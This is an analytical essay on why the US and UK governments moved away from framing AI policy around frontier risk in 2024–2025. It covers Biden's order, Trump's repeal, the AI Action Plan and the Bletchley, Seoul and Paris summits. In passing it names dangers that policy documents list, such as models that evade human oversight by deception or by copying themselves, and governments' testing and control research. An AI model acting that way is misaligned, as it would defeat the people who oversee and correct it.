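# The 2024–2025 retreat from frontier-risk framing and what it implies about the 2023 turn

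## The 2023 turn, and how passing attention differs from changed belief

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. During 2023 the American and British governments began to describe AI policy mainly as protection against severe harm from these models through weapons misuse, large cyberattacks, or loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction in ways people cannot correct. This is frontier-risk framing, and the 2023 turn is its adoption by the two governments and their summit partners. In 2024 and 2025 they dropped it from much official speech and some policy. President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, a summit in Paris concentrated on putting AI to use, and both countries removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing institutes. The retreat was never complete, and in 2026 the United States partly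 resumed government testing of frontier models.

The retreat is relevant to why officials took up frontier risk in 2023. They may have done so because it was widely discussed, or because they had come to think the danger was real. Either motive would have led to much the same speeches at the time.

### What governments did in 2023

The main actions of the 2023 turn took place within eight days. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, British prime minister Rishi Sunak quoted a statement that hundreds of AI experts had signed earlier that year: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. He also announced a British AI Safety Institute.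 Computer Weekly reported that a risk paper his government released that month also listed loss of human control.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) lists evasion of human control among the serious risks and requires developers to report test results to the government. Trump described it as already revoked in a later order (Federal Register, 2025). On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said at the American embassy in London that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity" (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She then broadened "AI safety" to cover harms already under way, such as a pensioner losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and announced a US AI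 Safety Institute. Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) placed the institute inside the Commerce Department.

The summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 and 2 November. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the European Union recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through misuse or "unintended issues of control". They promised to cooperate and meet again but adopted no binding rules. A smaller group then met on safety testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI developers, but not China.

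On the second day Sunak launched the British institute. According to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it was to test frontier models before and after release and to study risks from bias to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that Sunak's government had originally set up to secure "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of large AI models, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The government moved the taskforce towards safety in the summer and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, all within one year. Biden's order placed a legal duty on developers and Britain did not, so the two governments later had different measures to reverse.

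### Salience and official belief

Salience is how much attention an issue gets at a given moment, whatever people believe about it. One can measure it roughly by counting newspaper articles, mentions in speeches, or the share of people who name the issue to a pollster. Official belief is what office-holders and agencies hold to be true about a risk. Nobody can count it, so outsiders have to infer it from what officials keep doing when it puts them at a disadvantage or when no one is watching. Someone who buys a smoke alarm the week after a fire down the street may be frightened or may want to look prudent, but someone who changes the battery every year for ten years probably believes that house fires are a real risk.

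A minister had little to lose by giving a speech about frontier risk in November 2023, when much of the world's press was at Bletchley, so the speech is poor evidence that the minister believed the risk was serious. Silence in 2025 is an equally poor guide to what ministers believed.

The retreat also has to be measured against what the speakers said they believed. Sunak said that some experts think loss of control will never happen, that the consequences would be incredibly serious if it did, and that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many developers themselves issue the warning. That amounts to a small chance of a very large harm, worth a testing institute and £100 million. A minister who talked only about data centres in 2025 would not have contradicted this position, though one who stopped the testing would have come much closer to doing so. The American baseline is less clear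 because Harris had put discrimination and deepfakes under the heading of "AI safety". An official who later rejected the term may have been objecting to that part of its meaning and not to the part about weapons.

### Theories of attention

Anthony Downs, an American economist, described the rise and fall of salience in a 1972 essay about environmental policy, long stretches of which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces. Downs divided the issue-attention cycle into five stages:

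1. *The pre-problem stage.* A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* Dramatic events, or something else, make the public suddenly aware of the problem, and people feel confident that society can solve it soon.
3. *Realising the cost of significant progress.* A solution turns out to need a great deal of money and sacrifices by large groups, often because the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars cause smog, and they also get people where they want to go.
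4. *Gradual decline of intense public interest.* Some people grow discouraged, some feel threatened and push the thought away, and some are bored. Meanwhile another issue is usually reaching its own moment of alarm.
5. *The post-problem stage.* The issue sinks into a long twilight of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Interest in a problem can decline without anyone losing their belief in it. People who turn away because they feel discouraged or threatened still believe in the problem. So even if frontier risk went through the whole of Downs's cycle, we could not infer from the fall in salience alone whether belief had changed.

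Downs also observed that institutions created during the alarm "almost always persist" after attention has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the War on Poverty that still existed in 1972, although poverty was no longer a central public issue. The survival of the AI institutes therefore doesn't show that they reflect real conviction, since they would probably have survived anyway. Downs added that a problem that has been through the cycle keeps a higher average level of attention and effort than one the public has never discovered. On that reading, the institutes are a remnant of the alarm.

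Downs's model fits frontier AI imperfectly. He wrote about American domestic problems, and thought that conditions have usually improved a great deal by the time the public takes an interest. With frontier AI the order is reversed, since the models kept growing more capable after 2023. He also wrote that problems that tend to go through the cycle share three traits: most people do not suffer from them, the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they do not stay exciting. Frontier risk had the first two in an extreme form in 2023, when hardly anyone had yet been hurt and a rich industry stood to gain. The third is harder to judge, because AI products kept exciting people even when talk of their dangers did not.

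John Kingdon, an American political scientist, shifted the question from the public to government. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) explains that he built his theory from interviews with people who worked on health care and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently: problems, the solutions specialists have already developed, and politics, which includes the national mood and who holds office. A policy window is an opportunity to join the three. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as often fleeting, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most windows close before anyone uses them. A solution usually has to be ready beforehand, because attention can shift suddenly to another problem before officials have time to develop one.

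The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarises Kingdon's account of what opens and closes a policy window. A new definition of a problem can open one, as can a change of administration or national mood. A window closes when the crisis passes, when the problem seems fixed, when no single alternative emerges, or when key people change. An election may therefore close the window for one policy and open it for the opposite policy, in which case the retreat could have happened without any decline in interest.

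Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for a jolt that pushes an issue up the agenda, which could be a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland, who has done much of the later work on the idea, limits it to events that happen at a definite time and place. By his definition, a potential focusing event is rare, does harm, strikes a specific community, and becomes known to elites and the public at the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is a standard case. Birkland calls such events "potential" because one can judge only afterwards how much an event focused attention, and he looks for effects over the following two years. He also warns that an event does not produce policy by itself. Advocates rush to attach their favoured remedy to it, and their opponents try to delay action until the debate has moved from alarm to cost.

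By this strict definition, 2023 had no focusing event. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 reached elites and the public together, but it did no sudden harm to any particular community. It might count as a symbol in Kingdon's looser usage. An issue that rises without a disaster has no victims or anniversary to bring it back, which is a reason to expect attention to it to be fragile, but not to think that the officials who dealt with it believed less.

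### A theory of belief

Another American political scientist, Paul Sabatier, explained how beliefs change in his advocacy coalition framework, which he developed from the late 1980s. He saw policy in any field as a contest, over a decade or more, between coalitions of officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share beliefs. He sorted those beliefs by how hard they are to change. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how far government should restrain business, and people give them up about as often as they change religion. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one field, and include views on how serious a problem is, what causes it and who should deal with it. They shift slowly, as experience contradicts them. Secondary beliefs concern matters such as instruments, thresholds and budgets, and officials compromise on them readily.

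The official belief at stake in the retreat, that frontier AI could do severe harm and government should test for it, is a policy core belief. Sunak and Biden both professed it in 2023, though they differed on a secondary matter, whether to put developers under a legal duty. Dropping a reporting rule or a name is thus weaker evidence of changed belief than ceasing to look for the danger at all. Sabatier also expected the core of a government programme to last as long as the coalition that introduced it stays in power, and he thought major change usually comes from outside the field, such as from an election. On his account, policies normally lose support when office-holders change, so we can infer little from that about how firmly the previous office-holders believed in them.

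### Five explanations of the retreat

The simplest explanation for the retreat is that attention faded. Officials took up frontier risk while it filled the newspapers and dropped it when another topic replaced it. This is Downs's issue-attention cycle, applied to ministers instead of the public. If this is right, officials never believed very strongly in the risk.

Another possibility is that the people who believed in the risk left office and were replaced by people who did not. Their belief may have been entirely sincere, but it had not yet become established in the agencies.

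Officials may also have changed their language without changing their work. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the British institute may have been renamed to align its messaging with that of allies, and that its fundamental objectives did not change.

Officials may instead have still believed in the danger but put competition first, because they judged that losing investment or losing ground to China would be worse. Ritchie and colleagues suggest a similar motive for the Labour government that took office in Britain in 2024. Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models but did not fully commit to a bill in its first parliamentary session, possibly because it feared that American companies would take their money elsewhere. Under this explanation, officials gave the risk less weight against other aims without changing their belief about it.

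The last explanation is revision, in which officials looked at new evidence and concluded that the danger was smaller or further off than they had thought. It is the only one of the five in which the same people change their minds about the risk itself. Some evidence supports it. Ritchie and colleagues cite studies in which models of the GPT-4 generation, which dates from March 2023, gave a lay person mild help towards a biological attack and gave an expert none. They also report, however, that OpenAI rated its later models o1 and o3 as "Medium Risk" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Officials who followed the evidence into 2025 therefore had better reason to worry more than to worry less.

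More than one explanation can hold at once, and the mixture may well differ between Washington and London.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the explanations apart. The table gives the answers one would expect if each explanation were the whole story.

| Explanation | Who changed? | What went? | After a fall in attention? | Does policy return on new evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded attention | The same people | Words first, money when budgets come up | Yes | Only if the evidence makes news |
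| Replacement | New people | Words and work, soon after they arrive | No, after an election or appointment | Only if the newcomers are persuaded |
| Words, not work | Either | Words only | Not necessarily | The work never stopped |
| Competition first | The same people | Duties that slow companies down; testing may stay | Not necessarily | Yes, once the danger outweighs the cost of delay |
| Revision | The same people | Words and work, with reasons given | No, after a finding | Yes, if it overturns the earlier finding |

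Suppose a science minister tells parliament in 2023 that AI-designed pathogens are among the gravest threats to the country, and in 2025 the same minister gives an hour-long speech on AI without mentioning them. This rules out replacement as the explanation but leaves the other four. If a successor had given the second speech, we would learn nothing from it about what the first minister had believed. Advisers and civil servants, however, often outlast ministers. Matt Clifford led the preparations for Bletchley under Sunak. As Ritchie and colleagues report, the Labour government then asked him to identify AI opportunities for the country, and the resulting plan continued support for the institute's testing. Giving the same person a different task looks more like a change in priorities than a new view of the risk.

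It also matters whether a retreat cut money, staff and duties or only changed the wording. Suppose one testing institute drops "safety" from its name but keeps its 150 staff, its budget and its access to models before release, while another keeps its name and website but loses two thirds of its budget and its best testers. A count of speeches would register only the first as a retreat, although only the second has lost capacity. An institute's survival alone should count for little as evidence of belief, because public bodies tend to persist whatever anyone believes. Better evidence is something inertia cannot explain, such as new hires, a new legal power, or a budget that grew in a year when ministers were cutting elsewhere.

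The order of events also matters. Suppose a country's newspapers print 400 articles a month on AI catastrophe in November and 60 by the following summer, and the ministry disbands its testing team that autumn. That sequence fits faded attention. If the ministry had disbanded the team while the papers were still printing 400, the decision would need another explanation. Real cases are harder to read for two reasons. First, governments generate some of the attention themselves. A summit on AI safety is a news story, so coverage may fall because officials stopped holding summits, rather than the reverse. Second, attention can fade just as something else changes. If one treats the release of ChatGPT as the moment of alarm, the two years in which Birkland looks for an event's effects ended in November 2024, the month American voters re-elected Trump. Attention declined and office-holders changed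 at the same time, so one cannot separate their effects by timing alone.

The remaining question is whether the policy comes back when new evidence does. Suppose a company's unreleased model, in a closed government test, finds a working attack on the software that runs a city's water supply. Perhaps forty officials see the result, and three months later, with nothing in the press, the ministry brings back compulsory pre-release testing. Public attention cannot explain that decision, so the officials were responding to the risk. Now suppose the ministry does nothing with the same result for a year, until criminals use a similar attack, the water supply fails, and the ministry restores testing within a week. The policy returns after the same finding in both cases, but in the second it took a focusing event to bring it back. Most real evidence about frontier AI reaches officials and reporters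 at nearly the same time, so a return to testing is informative mainly where one can show what officials knew and had begun to do before the headlines.

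## The repeal of Biden's executive order on AI

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The repeal's effect depends on what the order legally required of frontier developers and how far the Commerce Department had implemented it.

### What the order required of developers

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or meant to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that was or could easily become good at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its three examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading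 human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from accessing those abilities.

Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from intruders. They had to report who held a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model) and how they guarded them. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

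Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it is trained, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for capability. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters theoretically able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

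Section 4.2 did not let the government block a model's release. If testers had been able to get instructions for making a pathogen from a model, the company would have had to report that and any steps it had taken in response, but the section would not have stopped it from selling the model. The section also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their servers. Biden based those rules on a national emergency over cyberattacks that had been in force since 2015.

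Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can supply the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that ran the scheme, had to justify safety reporting on those grounds. It argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software would come to rely on frontier models, so the government needed to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. It raised the danger from the models themselves last, as a reason for the defence industry to prepare for enemies who use them. The argument is reasonable but indirect, and it left the duty open to attack. By the summer of 2024 some Republicans and technology companies were trying to block this use of the Act, according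 to Politico reporting cited in Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024).

### What Commerce had done by January 2025

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Bureau sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a rule to turn that single request into a standing duty. A company planning a training run above 10²⁶ operations within the next six months would have to notify the Bureau every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The Bureau estimated that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It thought that between zero and 15 companies crossed the thresholds, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models.

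The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the Bureau never issued a final rule. The rule's entry in an online archive of AI laws, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lists it only as a proposal. When Trump took office, the duty that had drawn most of the industry's objections consisted of a single survey and a draft rule.

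Agencies had finished most of the order's other tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged the order's tasks essentially complete and concluded that the repeal in itself had little substantive effect. Six months earlier, a trade-association source had told Defense One much the same, with the reporting duty as the one exception. The White House budget office had issued rules on how agencies could use AI, and the government had finalised a rule on discrimination by AI systems in health programmes. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, agencies reported over 1,700 uses of AI by the end of 2024, up from 757 a year before. "Complete" may slightly overstate the record, though, because many of the tasks were plans and frameworks, which have an effect only while somebody keeps acting on them.

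### The promise to repeal it

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Trump promised to cancel the order. CNN (2023) covered the rally on 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed the order. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, Trump's complaint is about free speech. He said he would also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" on his first day, and claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had used AI to censor political speech. Biden's order hardly touches the subject. As Defense One pointed out, the nearest it comes is a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

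In July 2024 the Republicans put the pledge in their platform, calling the order "dangerous" and saying that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Fortune reported more specific objections that month from some of Trump's new supporters in Silicon Valley. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, criticised the computing threshold and worried that the United States would hold itself back while China pressed ahead. His partner Ben Horowitz read the platform's pledge aloud on their podcast and said it sounded like a good plan. The two had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, told a Senate hearing that worry about AI was leading to premature regulation that would entrench the big technology companies.

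Fading attention to frontier risk probably doesn't explain the repeal, because Trump spoke against the order in Iowa only a month after Bletchley, when the risk was still getting a great deal of attention. The change of president is a much better explanation, since voters replaced the president who had signed the order with one who had campaigned against it. Trump's view of the risk itself is less clear. Neither his reported remarks in Iowa nor the platform includes a denial that a model could help someone build a weapon.

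The promise may still have been politically easy to keep because few people vote on AI policy. An Ipsos poll in the autumn of 2023 found that over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's initiatives, including tools and tests to make sure that AI systems are safe. But Fortune reported that AI was not yet a top concern for voters, and Trump mentioned it only once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need.

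### One item among 78

Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) on inauguration day. It revokes 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, listed roughly by date. The AI order is the fifty-ninth, item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank.

In the preamble to Order 14148, Trump attacks diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, orders that he says opened the borders, and "climate extremism", which he blames for inflation and for overburdening businesses. He doesn't mention AI there or in section 3, on carrying out the revocations, where he tells agency heads to "take immediate steps to end Federal implementation of unlawful and radical DEI ideology". That instruction gave officials little guidance on training-run reports. It does bear on another part of Biden's order, which made equity and civil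 rights one of its eight principles, and it suggests what the platform meant by "Radical Leftwing ideas". Order 14148 doesn't show whether anyone in the new White House had considered section 4.2 of Biden's order at all.

However, Trump had singled out the AI order for over a year, so its inclusion on the list was deliberate. He left some of Biden's AI policy in place. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, noted the next day that the list omitted Biden's January 2025 order on energy for data centres, and attributed this to Trump's wish to see the AI sector grow.

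Two months later Trump had to report the repeal to Congress, because Biden's order had amended the 2015 order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In his letter, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he stated that the emergency remains in effect. Trump therefore kept the legal basis for Biden's cloud rules but dropped the instruction to write them.

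### Order 14179 and the review

Trump gave his reasons on 23 January, when he signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), describes Biden's requirements as a burden that would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership, and calls government control over AI development "onerous and unnecessary". Neither document discusses whether the dangers in section 4.2 are real. If officials had concluded from the evidence that the danger was smaller than Biden thought, these documents were the obvious place to say so.

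Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The president's science adviser, special adviser for AI and crypto, and national security adviser had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy or hindered it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures had told Defense One before the election that agencies would have to go through rulemaking again to undo any final rule.

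The order also gave officials a good deal of discretion. Its policy is meant to serve national security as well as competitiveness, so an official could defend a test for bioweapons risk under it. The Council on Foreign Relations thought the administration might keep the measures that supported American leadership and cut the reporting requirements, repeal everything and start again, or repeal everything without replacing it. Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that the order was a "placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy, and that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies.

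### What became of the old measures

The reporting duty lapsed with the order, so the Bureau no longer had a reason to finish its rule. The Defense Production Act is still in force, however, and a later president could use it to restore the duty without asking Congress.

Order 14179 gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda. The office replaced the rules on agencies' own use of AI with new guidance, M-25-21.

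The administration dropped one rule on AI chip exports but kept the policy of restricting them. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) raised the question of whether the repeal would affect the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule from Biden's last weeks in office that limited exports of advanced AI chips country by country. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. But the White House's *AI Action Plan*, published that July, has headings on enforcing export controls on computing power more strictly and closing loopholes in the controls on chip-making.

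Developers gave the American AI Safety Institute access to their models voluntarily, so the testing agreements did not depend on the repealed duty. Order 14179 does not mention the institute, which Commerce renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

The most surprising document to survive the repeal is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. Biden issued it in October 2024, as his AI order required, and it sets out a much fuller testing programme than the order did. It directed the AI Safety Institute to try, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the building of other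 models that could do these things. The memorandum also directed the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

Trump could have rescinded NSM-25 on his first day, as Shaw (2025) noted beforehand in *The National Security Memo on AI*. Order 14148 instead gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind. That deadline passed in early March 2025, but NSM-25 remained in force until 5 June 2026. Security officials may have kept it because they valued the testing programme, or they may equally have neglected it.

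Its successor, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders the security agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that their systems are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" in the memorandum. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, stresses that it brings testing inside the security agencies, whereas Biden had sent it through NIST, a civilian body. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is more critical, as the title of its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) indicates. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats the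 memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn towards caution. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because EPIC is mainly concerned with civil liberties and Klare with control of advanced models.

### What the AI Action Plan kept

The action plan that Order 14179 called for appeared on 23 July 2025. The text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) contains one complaint about Biden's order, that it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That complaint is about rules that might have followed the order and has little to do with its existing reporting duty.

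The plan keeps much of the order's work on severe harm. It recommends that CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* links this recommendation to a similar provision in NSM-25. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, the plan acknowledges that such models may eventually help people design new biological or chemical threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan also calls for CAISI to work with industry to include AI in the standards for cyber incident response teams.

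| Subject | Order 14110 (2023) | AI Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Assess how AI could help make them; screen orders for synthetic DNA | Evaluate frontier models for the risk; screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Cyberattacks | Companies report what their tests found about exploiting software | Evaluate frontier models for the risk; prepare incident teams for AI |
| Testing of frontier models | Companies must share their results | Government tests in partnership with developers |
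| Human control | Its evasion is one of three listed dangers | A research goal, so that the military can rely on AI |
| Equity | One of eight guiding principles | NIST removes references to DEI from its risk guidance |

The two documents differ most in their reasoning about control. Biden's order treated a model that evades human control as a danger in itself. The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends a research programme on interpretability and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency. It does so for the practical reason that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake. A researcher might still do the same experiments under either document.

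Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the group's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that the plan was about "increasing oversight of AI systems while maintaining a hands-off approach" to firm rules. That fits the competition-first explanation, except that the officials were new. In Sabatier's terms, the new officials seem to have shared their predecessors' policy core belief that frontier models could do severe harm, while rejecting a secondary belief about legal duties. The plan alone is weak evidence of this, because it is a list of recommended actions, and officials can recommend an evaluation without funding the staff to carry it out.

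### Did Biden's order politicise the issue?

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market R Street Institute, blames Biden's method for the backlash. In July 2024 he told Nextgov/FCW that using so much unilateral authority in a 110-page order "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". He said the White House should have worked with Congress first. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he calls the order an attempt to make AI laws "by executive decree". If he is right, the American retreat was a reaction to how Biden had acted, and is weak evidence of how seriously either party took the risk.

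The claim that the order politicised AI has some merit. Trump had signed orders on AI in 2019 and in the last weeks of his first term, and Fortune notes that those policies carried over into the Biden administration. There was no similar continuity in 2025. By then repeal had also become a victory for one camp over another. A former Pentagon technology official, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), celebrated the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels" (people who want to slow AI down) had worked hard to obtain. But Trump revoked 77 other measures the same day, most of them unrelated to AI, and his complaint in Iowa was about censorship, which had little to do with the order, so he might well have repealed a shorter order too.

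The claim that Biden's order derailed Congress's work on AI is weaker. Congress had legislated on AI before. A hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) cites the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law as part of the annual defence act for 2021. But Congress had passed no broad rules for AI before Biden signed his order, so there was little for him to derail. In 2023, senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a bill to label AI-made content. It stalled over objections about practicality and free speech, according to The Washington Times (2024), and those objections would have applied whatever Biden had done. The parties also continued to cooperate after the order. The hearing paper cites a bipartisan House task force's report on AI, which came out in December 2024, fourteen months after Biden signed.

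Congress might have passed a bill if Biden had not issued the order, but there is no way to know. The record does support Thierer's narrower point that Biden chose an instrument his successor could undo alone. Trump needed one signature to end the reporting duty. He would have needed a new round of rulemaking if the Bureau had finished its rule, and a vote in both houses if Congress had written the duty into law.

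## The Paris AI Action Summit

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, leaders, company heads and researchers from about 100 countries met in Paris for the AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park and continued in Seoul in May 2024. Each summit had a different host, which chose the agenda, and French officials had doubted the frontier-risk framing well before 2025. The differences between the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement therefore do not by themselves show that governments changed their minds about frontier risk in the fifteen months between them.

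### What governments and companies promised at Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit. They dropped "safety" from its name and added two aims, innovation and inclusivity, which meant sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries and vulnerable groups. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints the summit's three texts. In the first, leaders of ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals".

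Safety remained an aim alongside the new ones. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, with six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. They described frontier risk more specifically than governments had at Bletchley. They agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could "evade human oversight" by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They did not mention cyberattacks.

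The ministers also planned to work out thresholds at which such abilities would become severe risks unless limited, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. A model that could coach a novice through growing and spreading a pathogen would presumably be above any sensible threshold, while one that explains what a pathogen is would be below it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the plan as the first agreement between countries to develop shared thresholds. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

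The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks, when it would deem them "intolerable", and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies, too, had until the Paris summit. The commitments were voluntary, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, welcomed them but said regulation would have to accompany them.

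Officials do not seem to have lost interest in frontier risk right after Bletchley. At the Seoul summit six months later, ministers described it in more detail and set themselves a deadline. But Sunak's government was still co-hosting, and some participants already preferred other subjects. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, was pleased that Britain and the industry had turned more towards misinformation, data security and bias since Bletchley.

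### What the Paris statement left out

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) sets out six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; environmental sustainability; and better international coordination. One three-sentence paragraph near the end covers safety. In it, signatories agree that AI's benefits depend on "Trust and Safety", commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments" made there, and promise to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity", meaning false and manipulated information. The paragraph mentions no other specific risk.

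| Subject | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris statement, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A severe risk | Not mentioned |
| AI that evades human oversight | A severe risk | Not mentioned |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Proposals to be ready before Paris | Not mentioned |
| Safety testing | Institutes to share methods and write guidelines | Not mentioned |
| False information | Not mentioned | A risk to keep addressing |
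| Market concentration | Not mentioned | To be avoided |
| Energy and environment | Developers should consider their footprint | A priority, with a new observatory on energy use |
| Jobs | Help workers to learn new skills | A priority, with a network of observatories |

Governments at Paris turned only partly from risk to opportunity. The statement promotes the use of AI, but its signatories also worried about inequality between countries, the dominance of a few companies, job losses and electricity use. They dropped the specific dangers that define the frontier-risk framing.

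They had settled on this before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a near-final draft, dated 7 February, with the same safety paragraph, word for word, as the final statement. JD Vance's speech to the leaders therefore cannot explain the omission, though earlier American pressure might. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, the environment and a role for the United Nations. The 7 February draft mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk, so any objection to mentioning existential risk must have come earlier or concerned another text.

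### How France designed the summit

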